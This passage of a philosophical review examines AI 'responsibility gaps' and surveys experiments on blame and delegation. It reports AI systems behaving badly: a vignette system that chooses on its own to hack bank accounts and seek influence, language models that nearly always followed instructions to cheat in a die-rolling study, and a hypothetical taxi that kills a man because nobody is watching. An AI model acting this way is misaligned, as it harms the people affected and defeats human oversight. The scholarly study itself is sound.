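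If the aim is to spare people a painful decision, they could draw lots, as three sailors might on a raft that can carry only two. Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are equal. But hospitals shouldn't allocate money at random, because some treatments help more people, or help them more, and someone or something has to weigh these differences.

A more difficult objection is that the managers are still responsible for choosing to delegate. According to Danaher, Ezio Di Nucci argues in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that delegating an outcome does not reduce people's responsibility for it. The managers would have been responsible for the allocation if they had made it themselves, so on this view they are just as responsible when a machine makes it.

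Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for the decision to delegate, but he thinks this decision can be blameless even if the allocation is bad. The farmers may be right to go to an arbitrator who then divides the field badly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the farmers can complain to the arbitrator, while the hospital's patients cannot complain to the machine in the same way. Danaher also argues that it was often unfair to hold people responsible for tragic choices. If that is true, the managers would not deserve blame even if they had divided the money themselves, so the machine doesn't remove any responsibility they ought to have had. At most it helps to break a habit of unfair blame, which Danaher hopes machines will do.

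Companies might also abuse the argument. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use "agency laundering" to mean hiding one's own responsibility behind someone or something else. In their example, Facebook's software let advertisers target antisemites, and the company blamed the system's complexity even though it controlled and profited from the system. Danaher replies that if a choice is truly tragic, nobody is evading a responsibility they ought to bear. To stop companies from merely calling a choice tragic, he wants them to justify delegation openly beforehand. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people who are unexpectedly harmed.

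Finally, machines may make tragic choices more visible and so harder to bear. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that some American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, produced more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that a system cannot satisfy every plausible standard of fairness at once. A programmer may have to write down a compromise that a judge could leave vague. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that combine many considerations without showing how much weight each one gets, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage.

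This reply is hard to reconcile with his answer about abuse. If the hospital cannot see how its system weighs one illness against another, it cannot easily show that the system takes the right values into account. A patient who loses treatment will also want to know why. Danaher accepts that every way of coping has drawbacks, and calls choosing between them a kind of tragedy in itself, but here the patient bears most of the drawbacks while the managers get most of the relief.

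### What Danaher needs from the gap

Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, so his thesis as stated depends on the gaps that Tigard denies. He could restate it without the word "gap", as the claim that it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible for a tragic choice. Munch and colleagues explicitly do this with their own argument, saying that even if there are no gaps, it still gives a reason to welcome some blameless harms.

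Danaher and Tigard would still disagree, because Tigard encourages blameless people to take responsibility, whereas Danaher wants to free them from that expectation when the choice is tragic. Tigard would probably approve if the hospital's managers met the patients who lost out and took responsibility for the allocation, but the managers would then be taking back the burden that Danaher wanted the machine to remove.

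Danaher's argument also applies to far fewer cases than Tigard's. The bystander's leg broke in an accident, and nobody had to sacrifice one obligation to another, so Danaher gives no reason to welcome a gap in that case. His argument would apply to deciding in advance whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

### Doubts about responsibility itself

Munch and colleagues defend gaps by arguing that being responsible for a wrong makes a person's own life go worse, even if nobody ever finds out. Their argument, which doesn't appeal to tragic choices or distress, imagines a government that can use either officials or an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. They assume that both make the same number of mistakes and that nobody is fully responsible for the system's mistakes. When an official wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant loses money and the official also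 becomes responsible for a wrong. To support their claim, they ask what a parent should hope on hearing that her daughter and another girl have injured each other in a fight that one of them wrongfully started. They think she should hope that her daughter didn't start it, even if nobody will ever know who did.

They conclude only that this is one reason in favour of the machine, and that other reasons may outweigh it. It seems a weak reason, because an official who makes an honest mistake after taking due care has done little that could ruin her own life, and an applicant who has been refused money for rent has a much stronger claim to concern.

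Gogoshin accepts that AI leaves gaps but questions whether the practices it disrupts, blame and praise, are worth protecting. Gogoshin thinks they were already flawed, because blame can make people defensive and often falls hardest on the disadvantaged. One example comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early days, Toyota dismissed workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so employees hid small faults, which grew into large ones. Quality improved only when the company began to treat reported faults as useful information. Gogoshin proposes that before an AI system is deployed, the people it affects should know how often it fails and agree to its use.

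The Toyota example raises a question about Königs's answer to the incentive worry. He shows that others may fairly blame the careless engineer, and he assumes that the prospect of blame would have made her more careful, but it might also have led her to conceal what went wrong in testing. Still, two or three success stories do not show that society could do without blame, and a factory whose managers want better cars is an easier case than a company that profits from a dangerous product.

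## Evidence from experiments on blame and from later papers

Both sides of the debate rely on assumptions about how people behave. Sparrow thought that people "baulk" at the idea of a machine being morally responsible for a death. In a 2016 paper, Danaher predicted a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it. Experiments can test assumptions like these, and also whether people behave worse when a machine does the work for them.

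### Whom people blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example of a war crime into an experiment. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after removing those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a factory and that the aircraft's pilot bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. Some were told that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions about causal and moral responsibility.

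Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, by 1.22 standard deviations in Germany, 0.80 in Japan and 0.62 in the US. Even so, the machine's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in Germany and the US, and close to it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and machine versions.

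This fits Danaher's prediction. It also suggests that people will often want to hold somebody to account, a condition Königs treats as optional. But the questionnaire named two candidates and asked people to rate the responsibility of each, so it measured their willingness to assign responsibility more than any wish to do so. Kneer and Christen worry that companies and armies could exploit this willingness by directing blame toward machines. They add that people partly excuse a commander who works with a machine, but participants' ratings of the general in their own study show the opposite.

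The results are mixed for Tigard. People seem ready to extend the practice of responsibility to a machine, as he expects. Kneer and Christen list him among the sceptics who might welcome the finding that people blame the general, but that finding fits Himmelreich's view better, since Tigard thinks that very often nobody deserves blame. Kneer and Christen also didn't ask whether anyone owed the soldiers' families an explanation, which is the kind of responsibility Tigard relies on most.

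Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. About 160 British and American participants read about a system that took money from bank accounts, and rated how much the system and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the user's blame averaged 87 and the system's 47. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose on its own to hack the accounts, the system's blame averaged 74 and the user's 50. In a third version the system also set its own goal, seeking money to gain influence, but the ratings hardly changed.

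The second version resembles Matthias's robot pet, because the user asked for something harmless and did not choose the method. Participants still blamed this user a good deal. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause and the user less of one, but their ratings of the machine stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that companies will deflect blame onto their products.

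Other results depend on the setting. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed an owned agent more than they blamed its owner. But the paper also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

### Why ratings cannot show who deserves blame

Even for those who put holding responsible first, such ratings are weak evidence of who deserves blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. The story's grammar presented the model as an agent in one version and as an instrument in the other. The events were identical, but the wording affected how much responsibility people assigned. Whether a company deserves blame can't depend on a reporter's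 wording, so at least some of these ratings must be mistaken.

A questionnaire also records only a first reaction. In the conversational model that Tigard borrows from McKenna, the accused can reply, and a good excuse may end the matter, but General Smith never gets to say what he knew about EMEX2. Someone who thinks responsibility consists in a practice therefore has no more reason than anyone else to treat a first reaction as final.

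The data are more useful for testing factual claims. For example, they are evidence against Sparrow's remark about what people find absurd, but they are not relevant to his argument about punishment.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The incentive worry is easier to test by experiment because it concerns what people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people played a die-rolling game. For each of ten rolls, players earned one cent per point reported, so they could gain by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The others instructed a machine to report for them. The share who were honest fell to about 75% when people had to specify what to report for each number, to about half when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between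 "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

The 15% figure rests on a somewhat strict measure of honesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used a continuous measure instead.

People therefore cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. This supports the practical side of the worry, but it doesn't show that a responsibility gap makes them cheat. A player who turns the dial toward profit has invited the machine to lie, and by Königs's constraint others may fairly blame that player. Cheating in this game also carried no penalty that players could escape by delegating. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions spare people the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest.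 An experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which Kneer and Christen cite, comes closer to the original worry. In it, superiors escaped more punishment when they delegated to a machine than to a person.

It is also uncertain how much of the cheating depends on the agent being a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and there was no clear sign that they asked the machines to cheat more. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though complying earned them money, while the machines nearly always followed the instruction. Köbis and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since surpassed, so the machines' compliance rate may be out of date. Still, a person who may refuse to cheat is a safeguard, and delegating to a machine that complies removes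 it, no matter who is responsible for the result.

### How later papers classify Tigard

Philosophers who map the debate disagree about where Tigard belongs. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, describe four camps. Pessimists think the gap is real and nobody can close it, solutionists think somebody can, trivialisers deny that it is a genuine concern, and differentialists distinguish several gaps or compare the other positions. They count Tigard's no-gap paper as trivialising, along with Königs and with Simpson and Müller, but place *Artificial Moral Responsibility* among the solutions because in it he considers holding machines themselves responsible. Their complaint that trivialisers ignore or underplay the problem is unfair to Tigard, who wrote a companion paper on how machines might answer the people they affect.

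In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman (2024) divides people into three groups: those who doubt that gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who accept them and are concerned. The concerned are either optimists, who believe people can fill the gaps, or pessimists, who doubt it. Tigard's thesis fits the first group, although his proposals for machines that explain themselves would suit the optimists.

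Da Silva's overview, *Responsibility Gaps*, describes Tigard's argument more exactly, treating him as a pluralist who thinks that one kind of responsibility can deal with an apparent lack of another. The reply is that if the kinds are distinct, closing a gap in answerability need not close a gap in accountability. An explanation may also do little for a victim who needs redress. This is a serious problem for Tigard because the reply relies on a distinction he himself makes.

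Brief mentions are a poor guide to Tigard's influence, because counting them would measure how much attention his paper gets but give little indication of how many readers agree with it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places him between fatalists and deflationists, as someone who develops forward-looking responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* cites him for the worry that alleged gaps may be accidents. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) even cites both Tigard and Königs for a "commonly acknowledged responsibility gap".

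### Papers that argue with him

Far fewer papers examine his reasoning. Two of them discuss the same passage of the no-gap paper. In it, Tigard points out that adults often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions, for instance because of implicit biases, and that others still demand answers from them. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant object that philosophers who share the views Tigard cites on this point think such demands need justifying.

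Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, accept Tigard's conclusion but not his argument. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches an email saying that a child has tested positive for HIV. The parent never sees it, so the child goes untreated and dies. Tigard suggests that people can respond to such harms by looking back at what designers or users did, or by looking forward and improving the machine. Søgaard and Stamatiou reply that blaming the designers requires a way to tell which errors they could have foreseen, and that repairing the filter afterwards does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

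They think nobody can separate foreseeable errors from unforeseeable ones. Training begins with random numbers, feeds in data in random batches and ends at one of possibly billions of solutions, all too complex for people to understand. They conclude that developers must be responsible for every error or for none. But Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that we face the same choice with human conduct, so technology has not created a new gap.

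Saving the conclusion that way has a major drawback, because Matthias's problem then applies to everything people do. The premise is also doubtful. The developers of a spam filter cannot know which message it will lose, but they can test how often it loses genuine mail and expect some of that mail to be important.

The 2025 Cambridge chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* relies on this difference between foreseeing a particular accident and foreseeing a kind of accident. It reaches a conclusion close to Tigard's without citing him. In its example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and owners of self-driving cars also know what kinds of harm can follow, so their lack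 of control need not create a gap. The chapter allows that a gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the harm but, like Königs, denies that such a gap must be a problem.

The epileptic driver seems blameworthy mainly because she took an unreasonable risk. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, but that knowledge alone does not make a careful driver blameworthy for killing someone. So the chapter answers Matthias's point about control well, but it gives no strong reason to blame people who took due care.

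*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage" for nearly the opposite of Tigard's reason. It argues that systems built to optimise cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them.

### New gaps and blameworthy machines

Philosophers have proposed further gaps despite such denials. *Owning Decisions* describes an "attributability-gap" in decisions people make with AI support. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot vouch for what they tell people either.

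Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, proposes a "proxy gap" for avatars that use generative AI to represent real people. An avatar might translate a lecturer's speech as she gives it. To get the result she wants, she has to let the software control how the translation is produced, and she cannot be sure that the avatar will say what she would have said. Constantinescu concludes that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the avatar's output, but thinks the person it represents can be responsible under four conditions, which concern their understanding of the technology, how well it has been fitted to them, their right to veto what it does and their control over the outcome.

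Constantinescu mentions Tigard in one sentence, as someone who thinks there is no gap to bridge once the concepts are clear. But avatars are a fairly easy case for Tigard because, unlike Vallor and Vierkant's patient, the people affected have someone to turn to. If an avatar's translation turns a lecturer's joke into an insult, the audience knows whom to ask, and the lecturer can explain and apologise.

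In October 2024, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte defended a mild form of the view that people should blame robots, in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. Kneer and Christen wrote that same month that nobody defends this view. Altehenger and colleagues imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is profit. It finds a man lying in a dark lane, calculates that stopping would take time and that nobody is watching, and runs him over. A human driver who did this would be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues reject the idea that calling a machine ruthless is only a metaphor, and they cite Tigard for that idea.

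They adopt a theory on which an agent is blameworthy if it acts as it does because it lacks a desire for something good. On one account of desire, to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Tesber's system rewards profit and is indifferent to human life. They argue that this indifference explains the death, because the designers could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill, which they could not have done with a dog.

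All this concerns attributability, the sense of responsibility that Tigard thought least plausible for machines. Altehenger and colleagues mean disapproval without resentment or punishment, and they accept that it cannot close a gap in who deserves punishment or who owes an explanation. In their example, people can also blame the designers for not taking due care. The designers could easily have made the taxi care about human life, but they made one that cares only about money.

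*Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) continues the discussion of whether machines can answer for themselves. It counts sincerity and an orientation toward moral standards among the requirements for answerability. Tigard's technological answerability requires much less of a robot.

Tigard does not appear to have published a reply to any of these critics. His "A Brief Clarification" (June 2021) expands on his own paper about artificial agents in moral communities, and it came out before Königs, Danaher, and Vallor and Vierkant published the arguments that bear most directly on his.
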